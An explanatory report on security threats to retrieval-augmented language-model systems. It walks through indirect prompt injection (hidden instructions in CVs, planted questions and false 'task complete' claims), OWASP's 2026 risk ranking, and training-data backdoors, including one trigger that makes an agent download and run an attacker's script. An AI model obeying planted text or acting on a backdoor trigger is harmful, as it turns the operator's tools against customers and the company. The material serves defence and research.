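# Security threats to large language models and retrieval-augmented systems, and the case for continued human review

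## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where attackers can reach it

A large language model is a program that generates an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and what it learns from them does not change until it is trained again. A model on its own therefore lacks information about last week's price change or a company's internal rules. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software supplies such information by searching a collection of documents, called the document store, for relevant passages and passing them to the model along with the question.

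Retrieval also gives attackers more to target. They can tamper with the training data, the documents, the index used to search them, or any other text the model is given. Organisations respond with technical defences, and some also have people check documents, answers or actions before anything irreversible happens. How well either measure protects the system depends on where an attacker can get in.

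### One question through the system

One example is a help-desk assistant at a hypothetical electronics retailer. Its document store holds 50,000 documents. Staff wrote 45,000 of them (manuals, policies, model answers), and customers wrote the other 5,000 (forum posts, reviews, support tickets). The assistant can send email and issue refunds, and it proposes 2,000 such actions a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock. A model that can call tools to take actions like these, over several steps, is called an agent.

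Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to make a useful search result. An embedding model, usually a separate program smaller than the language model, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A database called the index stores the embeddings alongside the text.

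Now a customer writes that a charger died after a week and asks for the money back. The same embedding model converts the question, and a program called the retriever looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the first entry measures how much a text is about money and the second how much it is about chargers, and the question's embedding is (4, 3), an arrow of length 5.

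| Passage | Written by | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Staff | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
| Forum post about a refund for a dead charger | Customer | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Loyalty-point terms | Staff | (5, 0) | 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.80 |
| Charger manual | Staff | (0, 5) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |

The retriever keeps the k nearest passages. With k = 2, it returns the refund policy and the forum post. The formula does not use authorship, so a stranger's post can rank above the company's own manual if it matches the query more closely.

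If the retriever picked five passages at random, and every document yielded the same number of passages, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of searches would return at least one passage from a customer. The true share at this help desk could well be higher, because the retriever favors passages that resemble the query, and customers tend to describe a problem in the words other customers use to ask about it.

Software then combines the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages into the prompt, which is the model's entire input. The prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund this order, this amount". Ordinary code, rather than the model, carries out or rejects the request.

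*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) puts most of this route into notation. The retriever R takes a document store D = {d₁, …, dₙ} and a question q, and returns the k most relevant documents, D_q. The question and these documents form an augmented question q′ = (q, D_q), from which the generator G, the language model, produces the response y = G(q′). Someone who can alter D can therefore alter q′, and hence y, without touching the model. The paper locates the threat to integrity where documents enter the index, and a threat to privacy where the model responds, since the model may repeat retrieved text word for word. In the paper y is a piece of text, but at the help desk it can also be a refund.

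### Four attackers

What matters about an attacker, for someone defending this system, is what that attacker can change and what they can see.

An outsider who can post in the customer forum or open a ticket can write text that the system later indexes. The outsider never sees the prompt and may never see an answer, but controls some of the prompt's words. Corpus poisoning is placing texts in the store so that the retriever returns them and they change the answer. If the planted text makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions, the attack is indirect prompt injection. It is called indirect because the text arrives in content that the model was supposed to process.

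Users control the question, see the answer, and can try again as often as the system allows. They can inject instructions directly, attempt a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent), or probe for the contents of documents they have no right to see.

Insiders are employees and contractors with legitimate access. Depending on their job, they can edit staff documents, rebuild the index, rewrite the developer's instructions or widen the assistant's permissions, and they may be able to read other people's conversations.

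Suppliers provide the language model, the embedding model, the software packages and the connectors to email and payment systems. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can alter a component before the company installs it. The alteration might be a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

One person can hold two of these roles, which is much more dangerous than holding either alone. A customer who posts in the forum can question the assistant to see whether it retrieves the post, and keep revising the post until it does.

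Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers differently, by access to the model's internals and by prior knowledge of the training data or document store. Combining the two gives four types, from the "unaware observer", who can only send questions and read answers, to the "aware insider", who has both the access and the knowledge. The scheme suits the analysis of leaks, where prior knowledge matters a lot. It fits the help desk less well, and write access is a better guide to which parts of that system need protection. A model supplier who knows the weights and the training data belongs to the strongest type even without having seen any help-desk documents, while an employee who can rewrite the refund policy, but has no access to the model or the embeddings, counts only as an observer.

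| Component | Who can write to it | Harm to secrecy | Harm to correctness | Harm to availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer documents (5,000) | Outsiders, insiders | Planted text leads to an email containing private data | False answers, unjustified refunds | Junk passages crowd out useful ones |
| Staff documents (45,000) | Insiders | Confidential files within reach of customers' searches | A falsified policy presented as official | Missing or blank articles |
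| Index and embedding model | Insiders, suppliers | A thief reconstructs text from embeddings | Wrong passages rank highest | Searches fail |
| Question and attachments | Users | Other customers' records in an answer | Refunds obtained by deception | Costly requests exhaust the budget |
| Developer's instructions | Insiders | Passwords in the instructions leak | Altered rules apply to every conversation | The assistant refuses everyone |
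| Language model | Suppliers | Training data resurfaces in answers | A backdoor changes chosen answers | The service slows or stops |
| Email and refund tools | Insiders, suppliers | Messages go to the wrong person | Wrong payments | Mass mailings block normal service |

The outsider appears in only one row, but the text in that row goes into the prompt and from there into tool calls. An outsider can therefore cause harm through the refund tool without being able to write to it.

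### The ten risks on OWASP's list

The best-known list of these dangers is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). In early August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition, which also groups the risks by the part each plays in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the grouping as a target with three rings: entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle, and final impacts at the centre.

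| 2026 rank | Risk | What it covers | Part in an attack | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent | Entry point | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it | Impact | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Amplifier | 6 |
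| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, datasets or software packages | Entry point | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or embedding data | Entry point | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or use up capacity | Impact | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Credible but wrong output that people or software act on | Impact | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Recovery of instructions, tool descriptions or policy text that users should not see | Amplifier | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
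| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Retrieval across access boundaries, reversal of embeddings into text, contaminated stores | Amplifier | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses model output without checking it | Amplifier | 5 |

The three impacts correspond to secrecy, availability and correctness in the component table. Eric (2026) notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the diagram gives all four amplifiers dashed outlines because each can sit in more than one ring. For example, excessive agency becomes the start of an attack when a tool is compromised.

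The list covers the model as a component of an application. For models that can call tools and trigger events, the project's leaders refer readers to a companion list for agents. OWASP first published that list in December 2025, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The help-desk assistant issues refunds, so both lists apply to it.

Advice throughout the 2026 edition shifts attention from the model to the controls around it. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders' aim of a system in which, "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". A detector is a model or classifier that labels inputs, outputs or proposed actions as suspicious, and it can be wrong. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs, such as a refusal to refund more than the customer paid. Residual risk is the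 danger that remains after both. One way to deal with it is human review, in which a person inspects documents, answers, plans or actions and has the power to stop or correct them. However, a person who faces 2,000 proposals a day may stop reading them closely, a decline called approval fatigue.

### Why prompt injection ranks first

Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project checked the vote against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, which interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers that found 6,639 of them (86%) detailed enough to sort. The vote received three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. According to Help Net Security, the leaders chose this weighting because "one noisy year of data does not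 get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

A plain weighted average of ranks would not have kept it in first place. A risk that ranks first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident record averages at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, where Invicti reports full agreement between the two sources, would average 2 and take the lead. The weighting must therefore have used something other than ranks alone. ReversingLabs describes the incident data as having enough weight to move an entry by a tier when the gap is wide, and a risk with a large lead in the vote could stay first despite that.

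OWASP's explanation for the gap is what it calls a defence effect. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," the report reads, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it. This may be right. But a rare attack would leave the same trace, and so would an attack that people file under another name. The number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = attempts × attack success rate × share of successes that enter the record under that heading

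The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If attackers make 100,000 attempts, defences hold success to 0.1%, and a tenth of the successes are recorded, the record contains 10 incidents. It also contains 10 if attackers make only 100 attempts, all of them succeed, and a tenth are recorded. Without a count of attempts, a database of successes can't be used to distinguish a well-defended danger from an uncommon one. Infosecurity Magazine interprets the high vote as a sign of how much effort teams spend on defence. This adds to the problem, because the vote is then evidence for the same explanation that is used to reconcile it with the incident data.

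Leaks of confidential data give further reason for caution, because security teams also work hard to prevent them, yet they rank high in the incident record. Some leaks may be accidents rather than attacks, which would keep the count up. Accidents certainly help to explain why misinformation ranks near the top of the record, though voters placed it near the bottom. A model can give a wrong answer without an attacker, whereas an injection attack needs someone to write the text. Comparing the two counts is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous a determined attacker is.

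*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the filing problem. The study collected 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components and were published by GitHub, the software-hosting site, between January 2025 and January 2026. Two of the researchers independently read a random 100 of those that affected relevant packages and labelled them with OWASP's 2025 categories. The most common labels were supply chain (44%), excessive agency (20%) and prompt injection (18%), and 37% of the advisories received more than one label.

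The advisories' data fields would not have revealed this, since none records whether a language model was involved. For example, the advisory for spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing, carries the standard code for code injection. That code correctly describes the programming error but omits the route to it, through prompt templates and model-generated text. Anyone who sorted incidents by such codes would undercount prompt injection.

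The study does not refute OWASP. The 18% figure does not measure how often attacks happen, because an advisory reports a flaw, which a researcher may have found before any attacker did. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around 18 in 100 runs from about 12% to 27%, too wide to separate second place from third. OWASP's classifiers worked on a larger and more varied collection. Still, prompt injection ranked near the top when people read the descriptions and could apply several labels, so labelling is at least as plausible an explanation as defence for part of the missing count.

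Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP ranking is easier to defend than the reason OWASP gives for it. A ranking of risks can be based on how much damage an attack would do and how many systems are open to it. There is a strong case for prompt injection on both counts, since it can start wherever a model reads text from someone the company does not control. But the ranking cannot show how often prompt injection happens. The help-desk company would have to measure that itself, by logging the attempts its defences stop as well as the ones that get through.

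## Why familiar software defences do not carry over unchanged

Prompt injection looks a lot like SQL injection, an attack that programmers first met in the 1990s and learned to prevent completely. The defence is simple, and it helps to understand why it works before asking what happens when someone tries it on a language model.

### SQL injection and a screening prompt

SQL is the language in which most business software queries its databases. Suppose the electronics retailer's website lets staff look up orders by surname, and a careless programmer builds the query by pasting whatever someone types between two quotation marks:

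`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '[typed text]'`

A search for Smith works, but a search for O'Brien produces an error because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by deliberately closing the quotation and adding a condition that is true of every row, which makes the database return everybody's orders. Other additions can change or delete records.

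The cure is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a query with a gap in it, and sends the surname separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the query without the surname, so it can only treat the surname as a value to compare with a column. A search for O'Brien returns O'Brien's orders, while an attacker's text matches no surname and returns nothing. The programmer does not have to recognise or anticipate an attack, because the guarantee covers every possible string.

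David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's screening program. Its prompt has the same shape as the careless query:

`Score how well this CV meets our requirements: [text of the CV]`

An applicant can hide an instruction to approve the CV by writing it in white text on a white page. A recruiter who opens the file won't see it, but the software that extracts the text will pass it to the model with everything else. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them.

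An obvious defence is to put the CV in a marked block and tell the model never to follow instructions inside it. Barach built such a block and reports that it cut attack success from 100% to zero, but the test used a short program in place of a language model. The program set aside the text in the block before looking for instructions to follow, so an attack inside the block could not have succeeded. A database treats parameters in much the same way, but a language model does not set marked text aside like this.

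The markers that separate instructions from data in a model's input are themselves tokens. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a given word starts as the same list whether the employer or the applicant wrote it. Later layers combine information from the whole prompt to predict the next token. Training can teach a model that text after a certain marker is usually material to work on rather than instructions, but this is only a tendency in its predictions, and no separate step enforces it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

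Pant and colleagues also offer a proof that models of this design cannot guarantee separation. It uses a formula for the lowest error rate that any test could reach in telling trusted from untrusted text by the model's internal numbers, when the two are equally common:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best test is wrong 5% of the time. The initial lists certainly overlap, since both kinds of text use the same words. The paper assumes that there is also overlap in the deeper layers, where a model could have used context to separate the two.

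The property that the paper proves unattainable is also slightly different from the one a defender wants. It requires a model to make the same decision however a request is encoded, so a model that followed every injected command in every spelling would satisfy it. The proof is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but it does not show how often a given model fails.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers a comparison with the confused deputy, a problem older than SQL injection. Hardy (1988) illustrates it in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same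 directory. When one user named the billing file as the debugging output file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both the user and the company, with no way to keep the two apart. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user supplies a capability for the output file, the company supplies one for the statistics file, and the compiler uses the right one at each step. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, and so cannot direct its output there.

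The help-desk assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts on a customer's request with the company's power to issue refunds. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers can limit the damage but cannot remove the weakness the way Hardy did. Capabilities worked for the compiler because each line of its code had one purpose, so once it held two capabilities it would never swap them. A model instead selects a tool by predicting text, and anything it reads can alter the selection. A capability therefore restricts what a manipulated model can reach, but does not make the model harder to manipulate.

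David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This advice seems right, but the premise that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" proves less than it appears to. A program that predicts tokens can still learn to treat two kinds of text differently, and researchers can measure how reliably it does so.

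### How well models tell instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured it with harmless questions. In one test the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has followed the request. The researchers placed each such question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not:

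separation score = (questions answered among the instructions but not in the data) / (questions answered among the instructions)

Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on a test of 9,160 cases. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test, and at 95% it still answered roughly 400 questions that it should have ignored. Further training raised the seven smaller models' average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average on the questions they were supposed to answer fell from 68% to 50%. The test was a little unfair because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to respond to users.

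Those models are long out of date. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones and distinguished two ways of passing. Suppose a model has to list the universities in a text, and someone has planted a question in the text asking which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has followed the question. If it adds Stanford to its list, it has treated the question as data. It can also leave Stanford out. Most tests count the last two outcomes as equally safe, but the model completes its task only if it lists Stanford.

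| System | Did not follow the planted text | Did not ignore the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign (extra training against injection) | 99.3% | 71.0% |

None of the 48 combinations of model, setting and defence did well at both resisting planted instructions and keeping them as data. A parameterised query does both perfectly, since it keeps the apostrophe in O'Brien without treating it as code. Keeping instructions as data matters at a help desk because customers' messages consist largely of requests. A ticket may say only "Please cancel the second charger", and a model that ignores that sentence is secure but cannot help the customer. In a further 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they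 ignored between 27% and 47% of the planted text. Hermon and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

Role labels have only a weak effect on how models treat text, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest why. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four open models, using identical web text under different role labels so that the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then labelled messages from real users as tool output, the form in which a web page usually reaches an agent. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, apparently because the models were relying on how the text sounded.

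This affected the models' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models tested are mid-sized, and the largest models may behave differently.

Changing a model's design can help. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list of numbers representing each data token by a right angle, so that the token's role as instruction or data is available from the first layer on. Separation scores were 12 to 44 points higher than those of ordinary models with the same training. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

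### Rewording and repetition

SQL filters deal with a small formal grammar, but ordinary language has endless ways to say the same thing, so David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Wording makes a large difference even without a filter. The systems Hermon and colleagues tested followed a plain planted question 12% of the time, and 37% of the time when the planted text first falsely claimed that the original task was complete.

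A fix for one input is therefore little evidence of safety on the next. Parameterising a query fixes that query permanently, but training a model against one attack provides evidence only about that attack and perhaps its close relatives. A model's resistance also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

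Models are also probabilistic. The software usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same attack can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. A success rate of 1% sounds comfortable until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

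If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred attempts is not many for someone who can post in a customer forum.

But real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

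The most likely explanation is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so the later attempts are made on the hard ones. If every attempt succeeds against 1% of targets and none succeeds against the rest, a hundred attempts on one target are no more likely to succeed than one, and the formula overestimates the risk. But it underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, or who finds one wording that works and sends it to a thousand companies.

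Prompt injection attacks now succeed less often. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates of 0.2% for one attempt on Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try. Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had survived 6,000 attempts, accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

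### The case for the old defences

An experienced security engineer could object that this attention to the model is misplaced, because software has never needed every component to be trustworthy. Browsers routinely run untrusted code inside a sandbox. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which makes buffer overflow attacks possible. Pant and colleagues themselves recount how roughly three decades of layered protections contained that problem without a single cure.

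On this view, a language model is one more untrusted component. Its operators should grant it only the permissions the job needs (least privilege), check its requests as if an attacker had written them, control who can read which documents, and verify where their software comes from. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), Semgrep, which sells security tools, recommends Hardy's capabilities as an existing solution for agents.

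The past neglect of known defences supports the engineer's view. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when parameterised queries were already available but few websites had dealt with the risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. In the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled, supply-chain problems were more than twice as common as prompt injection.

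The engineer is largely right about the refund tool. If ordinary code pays refunds only on the logged-in customer's own orders, only to the original card and never above the price paid, the most a completely deceived assistant can do with this tool is give customers refunds they aren't owed. David C also prioritises rules of this kind over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model.

But the old controls need some rethinking when they are applied to an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. A more basic difficulty is that permissions do not govern judgement. The CV screener may be allowed only to produce a score, but a false score is what the dishonest applicant wants, and no access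 rule can distinguish it from an honest one. The help desk has the same problem when planted text leads to a wrong answer about, say, whether a swollen battery is safe to charge.

The table groups attack classes by how well established defences work against them. These defences work much as before against inherited attacks but only partly against changed ones. No established defence removes the cause of the new attacks.

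| Attack class | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, direct or indirect | New | Mistaking data for instructions is an old fault, but the old cure needs a formal boundary that the model lacks |
| Jailbreak | New | The barrier is a trained tendency to refuse, which wording alone can overcome |
| Extraction of training data | New | The model can repeat text it was trained on, and no file permission covers what its weights have absorbed |
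| Corpus poisoning | Changed | Write permissions help, but customers have a legitimate right to post, and a relevant post can shape an answer |
| Backdoor in a model | Changed | A signature shows that nobody altered the file after signing, but inspectors cannot read planted behaviour from the weights as they can read source code |
| Misuse of tools through a deceived model | Changed | Least privilege limits the harm, but an attacker can still turn any permission the model holds to a bad use |
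| Reconstruction of text from stolen embeddings | Changed | Encryption and access control still apply, but to numbers that staff may not recognise as confidential text |
| Retrieval of documents a user may not read | Inherited | Ordinary access checks work if the software applies them before the text enters the prompt |
| Compromised software packages | Inherited | The packages are ordinary code, open to the usual checks of origin and version |
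| Harmful model output passed to other software | Inherited | The receiving program can treat it like any untrusted input, for example with parameterised queries |
| Exhaustion of capacity or budget | Inherited | Rate limits and spending caps still work, though one long request can cost far more than a short one |

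## Checking the model and the software it is built from

The help-desk company depends on suppliers for its models and much of its other software, so it has to decide what to trust before it installs anything. Security teams have had decades to develop checks for tampered software packages. Tampering with a model is harder to find, because an attacker may only have published text that the developer later collected for training.

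### How training text plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the next token in each training document more probable. If enough documents contain an odd phrase followed by a certain kind of text, the model learns to continue the phrase that way. An attacker can supply such documents to plant a backdoor, in which the phrase is the trigger and the continuation is the target behaviour. The trigger rarely appears in other text, so the model otherwise behaves normally. A company can delete a poisoned document from its own document store, but deleting a training document does not change a model already trained on it.

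Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

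Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The target behaviour was therefore harmless gibberish. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the tokens before it. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of those tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

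Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic limits the figure of 250 to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. The researchers measured the gibberish before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

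### From gibberish to commands

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the later stages of training. The researchers trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to teach the models to follow instructions and operate a command line. The target behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

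One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the file path | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
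| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the shares of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. A success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the highest figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is 93%. An 8% rate is still enough for an attacker whose trigger appears every day.

The most effective poison stated the rule as a fact, in prose that looked like a manual page or a programmer's note on a code change. Imitation conversations, which a filter could recognise by their formatting, reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a copied response more easily than something the model has learned as knowledge.

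The attack needed far more than 250 documents, though. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 short documents. When they used only 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 longer ones. So with a similar amount of text, models reliably learned to produce gibberish but barely learned a command that survived later training. Hu and colleagues tested the smaller numbers of documents only with the weaker trigger, and the file-path trigger might have worked better.

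It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in Hu's experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found evidence of the opposite. It planted comments in public web discussions to make models prefer one of two named entities. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with around a billion parameters kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary training examples often relate to a model's general preferences and can correct them, but they almost never contain a backdoor's trigger.

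Developers can filter training text, but an attacker can compensate by planting more documents. If a filter removes 99% of the planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000.

An attacker needs much less poisoned data to compromise a model during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tampering with 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) made the attack succeed on over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. The help-desk company would face this risk if it fine-tuned a model on old support tickets. A customer could write 90 tickets, but each training example also includes the desired answer, which comes from staff or contractors. The company therefore needs closer controls on the people who write and select those answers than on customers.

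### What tests and detectors can find

A company would normally test a new model on a set of typical questions, and Hu's poisoned models would have passed. The 4-billion-parameter versions averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before the later training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and without the trigger they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

More test prompts do not help much. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

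Testing can also miss common triggers if they are absent during the tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the trigger was the current year in the developer's instructions, so a model could pass every test in one year and misbehave in the next. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that other researchers have spread a trigger over several messages or used fine-tuning itself as the trigger.

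Specialised detectors do better than question sets. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed target output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. On those figures, a clean scan cuts the odds of such a backdoor to about an eighth of their previous level. With so few clean models, though, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The scanner did less well on a backdoor that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, finding a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

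Another approach looks for signs of a trigger without reconstructing it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that turned abusive when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most likely triggers. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have suggested to an investigator that the trigger was related to deployment.

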